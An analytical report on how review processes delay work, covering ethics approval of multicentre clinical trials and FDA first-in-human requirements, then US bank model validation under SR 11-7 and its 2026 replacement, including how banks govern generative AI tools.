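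| Route to approval | Countries | Hospitals with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local board only | Austria, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland | 10 | 50 |
| One approval for the whole country | Denmark, Finland, France, Norway, Sweden | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a local feasibility check | Netherlands, United Kingdom | 15 | 104 |
| Central approval, then a full local review | Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy | 17 | 189 |

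Most hospitals in the last row had to wait for a central board and then for their own board to examine the whole protocol again. The row's median is 91 days longer than the median where one approval covered the country. Even a light local check could take a very long time. All nine British hospitals needed local permission after the same national committee had approved the study, and they took between 58 and 535 days, so most of that variation presumably arose locally.

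A single national approval still took about twice as long as a local one, and further local review can't explain that difference. Part of the reason may be which countries used local boards. Only ten of the fourteen hospitals with local review had usable data, and two of those, in Romania and Serbia, got approval in one day. Leaving out these two raises the local median to about 61 days, still well below the 98 days for national approval. But three of the remaining eight results came from Spain, where approval took 69, 179 and 349 days. No country used both systems, so the study can't separate the effect of central review from other differences between countries.

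Norway had the slowest national approval, at 233 days. Researchers there spent 67% of that time answering the board's questions, so the board itself had the application for about 77 days. By the same calculation, Denmark's board had it for about 35 of 114 days. Faster answers from researchers would have shortened both approvals, although a board that asks more questions also gives researchers more to answer. Central review led to extra rounds of questions at 73% of hospitals, compared with 20% for local review.

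The median wait per hospital also understates how long local review delays a study that needs all its hospitals. In France, one approval let seven hospitals start on day 98. In Spain, one hospital could start on day 69, but another had to wait until day 349. Local boards suit studies that can begin wherever permission comes first, while studies that need most of their sites to begin have more to gain from a single decision.

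The delay in getting the first approval is clearest in a trial of a monitoring device at four American children's hospitals. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, Hunter (not the critic of the lives-lost estimates), Willson and colleagues (2024) report that the single board took 42 weeks to approve the first hospital, although elsewhere they give the time as 11 months. The later hospitals took an average of 4 weeks each. The average for all four was 13.5 weeks, almost the same as the 14 weeks that local processing took at these hospitals. With twenty hospitals and the same times, the average would fall to about 6 weeks, because the slow first approval would be averaged over more hospitals.

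In this trial, though, the single board seems to have added to the local work instead of replacing it. The two averages, 13.5 and 14 weeks, add up to a little over six months, close to the six and a half months that Hunter and colleagues report for ethics processing as a whole. Contract negotiations averaged 41 weeks and budgets 36, so a 4-week approval was unlikely to have delayed the first patient at the later hospitals.

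Reliance agreements can also be slow themselves. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) followed 85 sites that all needed one board's approval but could take different routes to it. Both the local step and the single board's approval took longest at sites that used the SMART IRB agreement. These reviews took place between 2018 and 2020, when the federal mandates were new and many offices were presumably learning the procedure. Sites at major research universities also waited 103 days longer than others for the single board's approval. If those universities used SMART IRB more often than other sites did, some of the delay associated with the agreement would be due to the universities.

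*Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* (Funkhouser, Levine and colleagues, 2011) cites an older trial of beta-carotene and retinol in support of central review. In that trial, cooperating boards cut the average approval time for substudies from over six months to one month. Substudies are a favourable case, because the boards already knew the parent trial and could reuse the same agreement. Overall, the evidence suggests that a single board saves time when hospitals actually stop doing their own review and when the arrangement is used often enough to justify the effort of setting it up, but a mandate does not guarantee either condition.

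Drug companies have long paid independent boards to review their trials. These boards are not part of any hospital and charge a fee for each review. IFP reports that their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Four New York medical centres founded one such board, BRANY, in 1998 because their own slow reviews made it hard to attract company trials. The growth suggests that customers find independent boards faster, but IFP's direct comparison is weak because it compares BRANY's review times with those of only one veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011. IFP bases its claim that this hospital was typical on informal conversations with academics.

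In an analysis of industry trials by Abbott and colleagues, cited by Hunter and colleagues, boards acting for other institutions reached decisions in a fifth of the time that local boards took. Drug trials, which used such boards more often than device trials did, had a median ethics review 20 days shorter and a median contract negotiation 33 days shorter. Yet their median start-up was only 10 days shorter, at 124 days against 134. Drug and device trials differ in other ways, and the medians for separate steps don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole start-up, but a faster review probably brings forward the first patient by much less than the number of days it saves.

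### Deadlines, staff and workflow

The National Cancer Institute tried setting deadlines for opening trials. An early study of 13 late-stage trials in one of its research networks had found that getting from the first concept to an open trial took more than 370 separate processes and a median of 784 days, with a range of 537 to 1,130. In 2008 the institute set up a working group on operational efficiency, whose strategies included setting a target time for each step, running steps in parallel, and simplifying contract and financial reviews. Kelly, Spreafico and Siu (2020) report in *Increasing operational and scientific efficiency in clinical trials* that the resulting absolute deadlines were 400 to 450 days for early and mid-stage trials and 540 days for late-stage ones.

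The late-stage deadline is demanding, at 31% below the old median and almost equal to the time the fastest of the 13 trials took. But Kelly and colleagues do not report how quickly trials opened under it, so the 244-day difference from the old median can't be counted as time saved. The deadline also excludes any work done before the institute evaluates the concept. An absolute deadline can lower the average opening time without speeding up any trial, because if the institute drops every trial that misses day 540, the slowest trials will be missing from the figures. The institute also changed the contracts and the order of the steps at the same time, so even a real improvement would not show that the deadlines caused it.

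Better applications greatly shortened approval times in the VA MI-Plus study, a trial of online education for clinicians who treated heart attack survivors at US veterans' clinics. The trial needed approval from dozens of veterans' hospitals. In the first phase of recruitment, in 2004, research staff helped each hospital prepare its application. In the second, the study team hired someone to oversee all the ethics applications and prepare a standard packet for every hospital. The median time from finding a local investigator to final approval fell from 255 days to 94. The median time from first contacting a hospital to enrolling one of its clinics fell from 323 days to 195. Much of the time saved on approval therefore carried through to the start of the study, which few studies of review time show.

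Funkhouser and colleagues mainly credit the specialist for the faster approvals. But the team also brought in two physicians to recruit local investigators, moved from personal contacts to cold calls at different hospitals, and had gained eight months of practice. These changes may explain some of the drop in approval time. As far as the paper reports, the review itself did not change. The specialist worked for the applicants, and the same kinds of committees examined the study before and after.

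At nearly every hospital, a research and development committee had to approve the study before the ethics board would review it, and this first approval took 80% of the total, or 93 of 116 days over the whole study. The ethics board needed only another two to four weeks, so a single ethics board would have removed at most that smaller part of the delay. A specialist who knew what both committees wanted could shorten both parts, and several research committees did ask for much of the ethics packet.

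Administrators at the University of California, San Diego, used timing records to find a delay they could remove. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, found that one ethics committee took a median of 53 days to review late-stage commercial trials run at several sites, significantly longer than the university's other committees took for similar trials. The committee was repeating the scientific review, although the FDA had already examined these protocols and the hospital could not alter them. After the university gave the slowest committees' chairs extra training and figures on their committees' performance, the median times became identical. This is better evidence than most before-and-after studies because the other committees served as a comparison group and the cause was specific, but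 it concerns one committee that attracted attention because it was slow.

The university's ethics reviews still got slower overall. Between 2013 and 2016, new applications per staff member rose from 69 to 72, and the median staff review time rose from 13 days to 25. Total approval time rose from 75 days to 86. The near doubling of staff review time after a 4% increase in workload is consistent with a queue close to capacity, although other changes may have contributed. Withdrawn applications rose from 9 in 2013 to 43 in 2014, largely because commercial studies ran past their deadlines. Approval times exclude withdrawn applications, so the actual slowdown was probably worse.

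Some of the slow cases at San Diego came from confusion about the rules. Registries, reviews of old medical charts and other studies that didn't test a treatment took longer to approve than clinical trials, although they generally carry less risk. Researchers asked for a light review of these studies when the rules called for a full one, and 63% of the applications wrongly described the study as a clinical trial. Requests to rely on another institution's board were also more common among the unusually slow staff reviews, which suggests that handing over review does not always save time right away.

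Hillery and colleagues, whose centre coordinated 13 consecutive multicentre trials between 2019 and 2024, tested a way of managing the start-up at each site. Under a standard workflow, the ethics, contract and training tasks ran in parallel, each with a target date. A "site navigator" met every site's team weekly to keep it on schedule, and an electronic system tracked progress. The trials used single boards, so the number of boards can't explain the differences between them.

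| Elements in use | Trials | Site activations | Median days to activation | Range of trial medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, navigator and tracking | 6 | 160 | 133 | 56–170 |
| Workflow and tracking, no navigator | 3 | 52 | 191 | 149–216 |
| Navigator and tracking, no standard workflow | 4 | 96 | 277 | 198–320 |

Every trial in the first row was faster than every trial in the last. Sites with all three elements also sent their applications to the single board sooner, so part of the gain came before the board's review. However, the trials were not randomly assigned to these groups. The leaders of the four trials without the workflow had turned it down because they wanted sites to go at their own pace, and they might have run slow trials anyway. The fastest group included two COVID-19 trials, which were urgent for everyone involved. The evaluators had also designed the method themselves.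 Even so, a difference of 144 days is large, and a good part of it is probably due to the method.

Only 31% of sites in the group with every measure in place met the 90-day target, and none in the other two groups did. This suggests that written deadlines have little effect without weekly follow-up calls.

### Clearer requirements

Before a company first tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object. This is external rather than internal review, but it is a useful test of the effects of unclear requirements. The US health department (HHS) concedes in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), its plan to keep early trials in the country, that the FDA has not clearly communicated what it needs for a first human trial. Companies have to guess, so they submit more than necessary to be safe. Some submit more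 than six months of data on the drug's chemical stability, when data covering the length of the trial would be enough. Others describe a commercial manufacturing process that they won't need for years, or run animal studies that do little to protect the people in the trial.

HHS estimates in the plan that asking only for what the first trial requires could save companies "up to 6 to 12 months", but it shows no calculation behind this figure. Companies that ask for a meeting with the FDA before applying take an average of 380 days from that request to the application. Saving six months would cut that time by about half, and saving 12 would cut nearly all of it. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the safety studies behind an application typically take 12 to 18 months, and some of those are plainly necessary. Saving 12 months therefore looks realistic only for a company that had planned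 a lot of unnecessary work.

Clear guidance may also fail to change what companies do, because extra studies can protect them from a clinical hold. The FDA can impose a hold, which forbids the trial to start, if it finds an application deficient. One study of cell and gene therapies found that holds over manufacturing data took an average of six months to resolve. An extra two-month study therefore saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of such a hold by more than 33 percentage points. That is a large reduction, and many superfluous studies must fall short of it. But a small company may not survive a hold, since investors treat it as a bad sign, so it has reason to do the study anyway. Companies will stop doing these extra studies only if they trust reviewers to stick to the published minimum. Participants at the Reagan-Udall meeting said that reviewers apply the existing flexibility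 inconsistently and rarely tell anyone to submit less.

The same participants gave an example of a delay caused by unclear communication. The law lets a trial begin if 30 days pass without an objection from the FDA. The FDA sends some companies a letter confirming this and sends others nothing. Companies without a letter have had to justify its absence to their investors, and some hospitals have refused to start. A short standard letter would take the FDA little effort and would remove a delay unrelated to safety.

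Little of the plan was in force by the end of 2026. The FDA had set up a telephone line for questions about first human trials and issued several draft guidance documents. In September the FDA (2026) began accepting applications for a pilot programme in which outside research institutions help companies prepare and check their trial applications, and the agency reviews each part of a trial application as it is ready. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot* reports that industry groups had asked before the launch for clearer guidance on what these institutions would do. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that the acting commissioner spoke of significant interest in the pilot in November, but this does not show whether the pilot saves time.

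TrialBlazer reports only that the FDA is considering rulemaking on single boards, almost four years after the agency first proposed a rule. Such a rule would not help most first human trials, because they take place at one site. Schell's *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* (November 2026) lists the Clinical Trial Modernization Act as a bill that senators introduced in April and sent to committee. The bill mainly concerns patients' costs, so passing it would do little to shorten reviews.

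### Australia's notification scheme

Australia is the model American reformers mention most. A company there notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, that it intends to run a trial. The regulator assesses no data at that point, and a human research ethics committee judges both the science and the ethics. HHS says trials can begin within 70 days of the final protocol, with approval in as little as 21 to 28 days. The number of early cancer trials starting in Australia each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and most of the trials had North American sponsors.

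These figures describe what the scheme can achieve, and the first comes from a document meant to alarm American readers about foreign competition. The 77-day average for ethics review in New South Wales in 2012 shows that Australian committees are not inherently fast, though it covers many kinds of research and review times may have improved since. Lower costs, which the Reagan-Udall report also mentions, could explain part of the growth in trials.

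Compared with Australia, American companies lose time before and after the government's formal review, which takes 30 days in the United States and which HHS calls comparable to Australia's. They prepare a larger application beforehand, and afterwards ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months. Some American ethics boards wait for the FDA's 30 days to pass before they start. Starting on the day the company applies could save up to a month without dropping any checks, and it is one of the few proposals whose benefit can be calculated in advance.

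Australia has combined two reviews into one, which works only if the remaining reviewer can do both jobs. The Reagan-Udall Foundation describes the Australian committees that handle these trials as commercial bodies with enough staff to judge laboratory and animal data. It says American university boards often lack expertise in toxicology and drug manufacturing. The FDA has proposed an optional notification route for some first human trials, but if the agency simply handed the scientific review to existing university boards, they might do it badly or slowly, or send it back. These boards already ask the FDA questions they could settle themselves.

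### Whether faster review protects people less

None of the studies of these reforms measured harm to research participants, so any judgement about safety has to rest on which checks each reform removed. The specialist in the veterans' study and the workflow with site navigators removed none. The same bodies still did the reviews, with better paperwork or an earlier start. San Diego's committee gave up a check on protocols that the hospital had no power to change. That check could in theory have kept a badly designed trial out of the hospital, but the remaining ethics review could still do that. It seems unlikely that any of these changes made participants much less safe.

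Single boards are a harder case because fewer people read each protocol critically. If each board had a 30% chance of noticing a hidden danger in a protocol, the chance that at least one of ten independent boards would notice it would be 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real loss from using a single board is smaller, because boards tend to miss the same things, and a board that does spot the danger protects patients elsewhere only if it tells the other hospitals. IFP argues that a single board that sees hundreds of similar trials may also notice more than a local board that sees one a year. No board refused the CENTER-TBI study, and the boards mainly asked for further explanation of its procedures, but the study was observational, so there was less danger to find.

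Independent boards also have mixed incentives. IFP points out that they have no stake in a university's grants or its famous professors, and it cites the death of Jesse Gelsinger. The university that ran his trial relied on research funding from a company that stood to benefit from the trial, and had granted that company exclusive licensing rights. But a board that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers. IFP wants researchers to choose their board so that boards compete on speed, clarity and rigour. Researchers can easily see how fast a board is, but they mostly experience rigour as inconvenience. Timmers and colleagues warn that researchers frustrated by long procedures may take their protocols to boards they consider less strict. Accreditation limits this, though its standards would have to test the quality of decisions as well as the paperwork.

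The proposals to require less evidence before a first human trial carry the most obvious risk, but could also save the most time. HHS says the studies it wants to drop add little to participants' safety. That is surely right for a long-term stability test on a drug that patients will take for two weeks, but less certain for some of the animal studies. HHS itself says that China's lighter route for doctor-initiated trials involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control. If one participant in a thousand suffers serious harm under the current rules, researchers would need more than 20,000 participants under each set of rules to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. Early trials are small, so it could take years of pooled records to find out whether the faster route was more dangerous.

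## Model validation in US banks under SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, estimate future losses and flag suspicious payments. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on how banks should check these models. The Federal Reserve published it as letter SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. Regulators wanted these checks, as they do ethics review of trials, but each bank had to organise its own.

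Some banks say SR 11-7 held back AI, while others say it provides a ready-made way to approve AI models. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

### What the agencies asked of banks in 2011

*SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2011) defined a model broadly, as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based entirely on expert judgement, as long as the output was a number.

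Validators were generally supposed to be staff who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically and added further checks. The agencies called the principle behind this "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence, so it is weakened if a validator's bonus depends on the launch or if the lending department can ignore the validator.

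In a full validation, validators assessed whether the model's design made sense and the evidence supported it, monitored whether the model worked as intended once in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of all their models, including those in development or recently retired, and to review each model at least once a year. A model could therefore lose its approval years after its first use.

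The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. SR 11-7 widened and formalised existing validation practice in 2011, so even data from before then can't show how fast banks would deploy models without any review.

### A credit model from proposal to approved use

Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to predict which loan applicants will default. The order of the steps before deployment varies between banks, but each step can delay the model.

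| Stage | What the bank does | What the model may wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | States the model's purpose, rates its risk and enters it in the inventory | A decision on whether it counts as a model, and how risky it is |
| Development | Chooses data and a method, tests the model and documents it | Missing data, or documents from a vendor |
| Submission | Hands the file to the validators | A free validator |
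| Validation | Examines the design and compares predictions with past defaults | Developers' answers and repairs, then a second look |
| Approval | Accepts the model, perhaps with limits on its use | A sign-off, or legal advice |
| Use | Monitors the model and reviews it regularly | Repairs, if a serious finding leads the bank to pause it |

Some of these waits come from legal requirements rather than from the validators. Fair lending rules require a bank to tell declined applicants why it turned them down, which is hard if nobody can explain the model's decisions. *From gatekeeper to coach*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a model risk manager at a large bank who raised this problem after the bank had moved its credit decisions onto opaque machine-learning models. If someone had raised it at the proposal stage, the bank could have chosen a simpler method with little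 extra work. This is the most plausible form of the rework argument, although one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

A purchased model can be delayed before validation properly begins. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association that runs a model validation consortium, surveyed institutions about their practice under SR 11-7. In the survey, 2% of respondents said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models. When a vendor's documents were deficient, 84% asked for more information, so the model's progress depended on how quickly the vendor answered.

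Long validations also work poorly for models that change often. If a vendor updates a model every three months and validation takes four, the validators will approve a version that the vendor has already replaced. The bank can freeze the old version, validate only the changes, or rely more on monitoring. Only freezing preserves the original form of review, and it means going without the vendor's improvements. The problem is much smaller for a conventional credit model that the bank rebuilds every few years.

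### Where validators' time goes

The available surveys cover how many models validators must handle more than how long a model waits for validation. RMA, a bank risk management association, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found an average of 175 quantitative models per bank, split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 44 banks, found that some model risk teams managed between 25 and 74 models, while one very large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999.

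Validators have to recheck old models, which takes time away from examining new ones. About three in four institutions in ProSight's survey gave their highest-risk models a full independent validation at least every two years. More than half of respondents said they reviewed models in every risk tier every 12 months, though a review is lighter than a full validation.

The effect can be large. Suppose a bank has the average 175 models and its validators can complete 100 validations a year (an invented figure). Revalidating every model every two years takes 87.5 validations a year, which leaves room for about 12 new models. If the bank stops revalidating the low-risk third, the recurring work falls to about 58 validations a year and leaves room for about 42 new models. The real gain would be smaller, because low-risk models are usually quicker to validate. Still, a rule about existing models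 can delay new ones even if the rules for approving new models stay the same.

*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, from the same Risk.net series, reports that banks are spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance and worry about whether their teams can keep up. About 30% of the institutions in ProSight's survey had stopped validating their lowest-risk models before the agencies changed the guidance. So some banks were already tiering models by risk under SR 11-7, and part of the excess work elsewhere may have come from banks' own policies or from what they thought examiners wanted.

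Hiring would help too, but respondents at banks of every size told ProSight that they had fewer staff than they wanted. When asked what stopped them from expanding validation, 69% named cost, 55% talent and 55% resources. The respondents work in model risk and would naturally like larger teams, but Risk.net's study also found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources. Extra work creates long queues when teams are near full capacity.

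Automation might shorten the queue without new staff. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* claims that automation can reduce validation time by 30 to 50 percent. For an overloaded team, waits could fall by much more than that, but most of the gain would disappear if the bank used the time saved to cut staff or take on more models. The estimate is a consultancy's claim about what automation can do, so it needs checking against banks' actual results.

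Outright rejection seems to be rare, at least for vendors. Although 14% of respondents told ProSight that their institution stops using a vendor that fails to meet its requirements, 96% had not ended any vendor relationship for this reason in the past three years. Most banks respond with a formal finding, a higher risk rating or closer monitoring. ProSight attributes this to banks' dependence on vendors, since building the same models in-house can cost too much. This dependence may leave validators with less influence than "effective challenge" requires. They can still delay a model or limit its use, and the 96% figure doesn't cover models that developers abandoned before submitting them.

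Review can also interrupt a model that is already in use. In ProSight's survey, 68% of respondents said a periodic review sometimes leads to a new validation, and 40% said their institution would pause a model after a severe enough finding until someone fixed the problem. A pause delays stable deployment, but it may prevent a larger loss. The number of pauses alone is a poor measure of model quality, because a bank that looks harder for faults would find more reasons to pause its models.

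### Whether the guidance slowed AI

Banks complain partly about how long review takes and partly about not knowing what the rules covered. When the agencies issued the new guidance, Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, said the old version predated generative AI and had "adversely impacted banks' ability to innovate". He blamed regulatory uncertainty in particular (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

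The 2011 definition of a model shows how that uncertainty could arise. A credit model plainly fits because it produces a number, but a language model that drafts letters to customers produces text, even though it calculates probabilities to choose each word. A cautious bank could treat the language model as a model and send it to validators who had no established way of testing it. Another bank could decide that it was not a model, but the guidance said that qualitative approaches outside the definition should still go through a rigorous control process. Either choice was defensible, but an examiner might disagree with it.

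The argument that SR 11-7 helped banks deploy machine learning is that a bank with a model inventory, trained validators and someone authorised to approve models didn't have to invent a procedure for reviewing its first proposal. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), a trade group, discussed applying existing model governance frameworks to AI in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and offered banks' practice as an example of how organisations manage AI risk. A trade group has some reason to present its members as well governed, especially when a government body is developing standards.

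Banks have been building separate governance for AI, which is some evidence that existing model risk management didn't work well for generative AI. ProSight found that 59% of respondents' institutions recorded AI systems in a separate inventory in 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. The share that gave responsibility for AI policy to a separate committee or working group rose from 4% to 28%. Some of the increase may come from a different mix of respondents, but Risk.net also found banks building generative AI governance in parallel to model risk management. Banks may have done this because the old process was slow, or because AI tools raise privacy, security and contract questions that model validators don't handle. The parallel process isn't necessarily faster, since Risk.net found that ownership of it was fragmented.

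Which inventory a tool ends up in makes a large difference to whether anyone validates it.

| How the institution classifies the AI system | What respondents told ProSight |
|---|---|
| As a model | 87% validate it at least sometimes |
| As a tool that is not a model | 60% never validate it, 40% sometimes do |
| In a separate AI inventory | 42% never validate it, 38% only sometimes do |

A product team in a hurry therefore has a good reason to argue that its tool isn't a model. If the team succeeds, the tool may reach users sooner, but that would be evidence that less review is faster than more, not that a clear process speeds up deployment.

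If validation under SR 11-7 was the main obstacle to AI, tools outside the model inventory should have spread faster than those inside it. ProSight's figures give this some support. Generative AI was in use at 75% of institutions and machine learning at 71%, even though machine learning had a long head start. But only 11% used AI agents, which most institutions also recorded separately. Agents are newer and can do more damage, so banks may have been cautious about them regardless of the guidance. Buying a writing assistant for staff is also much easier than building a credit model, and a bank with one small pilot counts as a user. Only 29% of institutions were operating and monitoring any AI use case within a well-structured governance process.

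Comparing AI use in banks with that in other industries would not show whether the guidance slowed banks down. Banks hold a lot of data and employed statisticians long before the recent AI boom, so they might use more AI than retailers even if the guidance slowed them considerably. If they used less, the cause might be old computer systems, privacy law or fair lending rules. Insurers or investment firms would be a fairer comparison, but their products and the other regulations they face also differ from those of banks.

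Surveys that ask firms what holds them back have a similar weakness, because "regulation" can mean many things. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of banks named regulatory complexity and compliance as a top challenge for the next 12 months. But McKinsey was describing the European regulatory environment, where SR 11-7 is not the main rulebook, so banks evidently find other rules burdensome too. In ProSight's survey, 67% of respondents named explainability as a difficulty in validating AI, more than named any other. That difficulty comes from the technology, and the law would still require reasons for credit decisions even without SR 11-7.

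The evidence best supports a limited version of the banks' complaint. The guidance probably delayed some AI projects by taking up validators' time with low-risk models and leaving it unclear how to treat generative tools. Both problems concern the design of the review, and they don't show that banks would have reached stable deployment sooner without any validation, which none of these surveys measures.

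### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) changed the scope of the review more than its principles. It retains effective challenge, inventories, monitoring and the three parts of validation.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks the agency supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
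| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods, with simple arithmetic and rule-based software excluded |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Low-importance models | Less extensive framework where models matter less | The bank may simply list and monitor them |
| Independence | Validation generally by staff without a stake in the result | Quality depends on rigour more than on organisational structure |
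| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Smaller banks can still fall within the new guidance if they use models unusually widely or their models are unusually complex. For other smaller banks, ordinary internal risk management should be enough. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year.

The agencies attributed the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) also mentioned its wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden. In a speech quoted by the compliance software company Tandem (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had argued that guidance should not stop banks from engaging with new tools. None of these statements includes an estimate of how many weeks the old guidance added to a project or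 how many the new guidance will save.

A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. This protection may matter little to a cautious bank, because its managers can't tell in advance which shortcuts an examiner will later consider unsafe.

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Suppose validation takes 12 weeks, and meanwhile the bank lets a new credit model decide a tenth of applications. First deployment comes 12 weeks earlier, but the bank gains only as much use as it would get from 1.2 weeks at full scale. Limiting early use is a sensible way to reduce the damage from a bad model, but it also means a bank could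 report a large improvement in time to first deployment while most of its customers were unaffected.

The most direct time saving should come from dropping the yearly review of unimportant models, which frees validators to work on the rest. Banks will see this benefit only if they change their policies and keep their validation staff. Banks that had already stopped validating low-risk models have less to gain, and a cautious bank may keep the old schedule because it is easier to defend.

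### Generative AI without the guidance

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance leaves each bank to determine the controls for these tools through its existing risk management. Novelty and rapid change are a fair reason not to write detailed tests, since a test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next. They are a weaker reason to offer no guidance, because novelty also makes banks unsure how to proceed.

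In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to encourage AI adoption by clarifying how the existing model guidance applied to it. In March 2026 bank trade groups wanted voluntary guidance with practical examples and "illustrative validation approaches", as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The replacement made the process lighter for generative AI, but did not give banks the clarity they had also wanted.

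Stanley (2026), in the American Banker article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to address the risks of generative AI despite its exclusion from the guidance. A commentary in the same publication (American Banker, 2026) similarly said that the agencies had left bankers to resolve many of the concerns themselves. It also cited a report that generative AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase may look large because there were so few cases in 2021, but a bank can be sued over a tool that no model guidance covers.

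Supervisors also kept asking banks about AI. According to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), routine examinations included detailed questions about AI governance, vendors and kill switches by the summer. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank might therefore have to answer an examiner's questions about a tool without having seen any published account of what a good answer looks like.

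The agencies planned to fill the gap with a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, promised the request "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express. Such a request collects comments and creates no rules, so guidance based on it would take longer still. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) had nevertheless interpreted the OCC's May risk report as a sign that guidance was coming.

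State regulators were the first to publish more practical material. In September, their umbrella group released the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so most banks could now at least prepare for the questions.

The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence, along with its expected future capabilities, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors. According to the OCC (2026), the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because SR 26-2's principles already cover other kinds of AI.

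The framework has sixteen components, including privacy, testing and resilience. Its main principle is that controls should depend more on the harm a failure could cause than on a tool's technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. A bank that checked only what counts as a model under that April guidance could miss the kind of agent the OCC described in November.

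Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the steps the framework suggests for a bank planning to deploy an AI assistant. Before deployment, the bank may write down what the tool is for, which data it can reach and what actions it can take, then rate its risk by factors such as the consequences of a mistake and whether someone can reverse it. Higher-risk tools may need a person to approve each action, while for others a person monitors the tool and can intervene. The bank may adapt how often it validates a tool, and how independent the validators are, if the tool changes constantly or comes from a vendor, which addresses the problem of validating a version that no longer exists.

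None of this formally binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI. Many probably will anyway, because it is the best available guide to what their examiner might ask. Using it to sort tools by risk could give banks much of the clear route their trade groups wanted, but treating every suggestion as a requirement could turn its sixteen optional components into a longer checklist than SR 11-7.

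Whether the exclusion removed a delay depends on what a bank was doing before April. A bank that had been putting every generative tool through full model validation can now choose a lighter check and may well deploy sooner. Banks that relied on SR 11-7 to decide what counted as an adequate check lost that guidance, at least until the autumn. The 42% of respondents who said they never validated the systems in a separate AI inventory had no validation delay to remove.

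These banks rely instead on people checking the AI's output. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review, while 22% tested whether the AI's answers were reasonable, 10% measured how often it made things up and 6% tested for bias. Human review lets the tool launch quickly but takes up time whenever someone uses it. If an assistant drafts 10,000 letters a month and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Testing the tool beforehand might show that some kinds of letter need only spot checks. It might also show that people miss the errors. Risk.net found that few banks formally evaluate whether their human checks work, so few would know at present.

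### How to measure the effect of SR 11-7

Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve and the OCC got the SR 11-7 guidance in 2011, but the FDIC didn't adopt it until 2017. Because of this gap, a researcher could compare how long similar credit models took to go from proposal to stable use in both groups, before 2011 and between 2011 and 2017.

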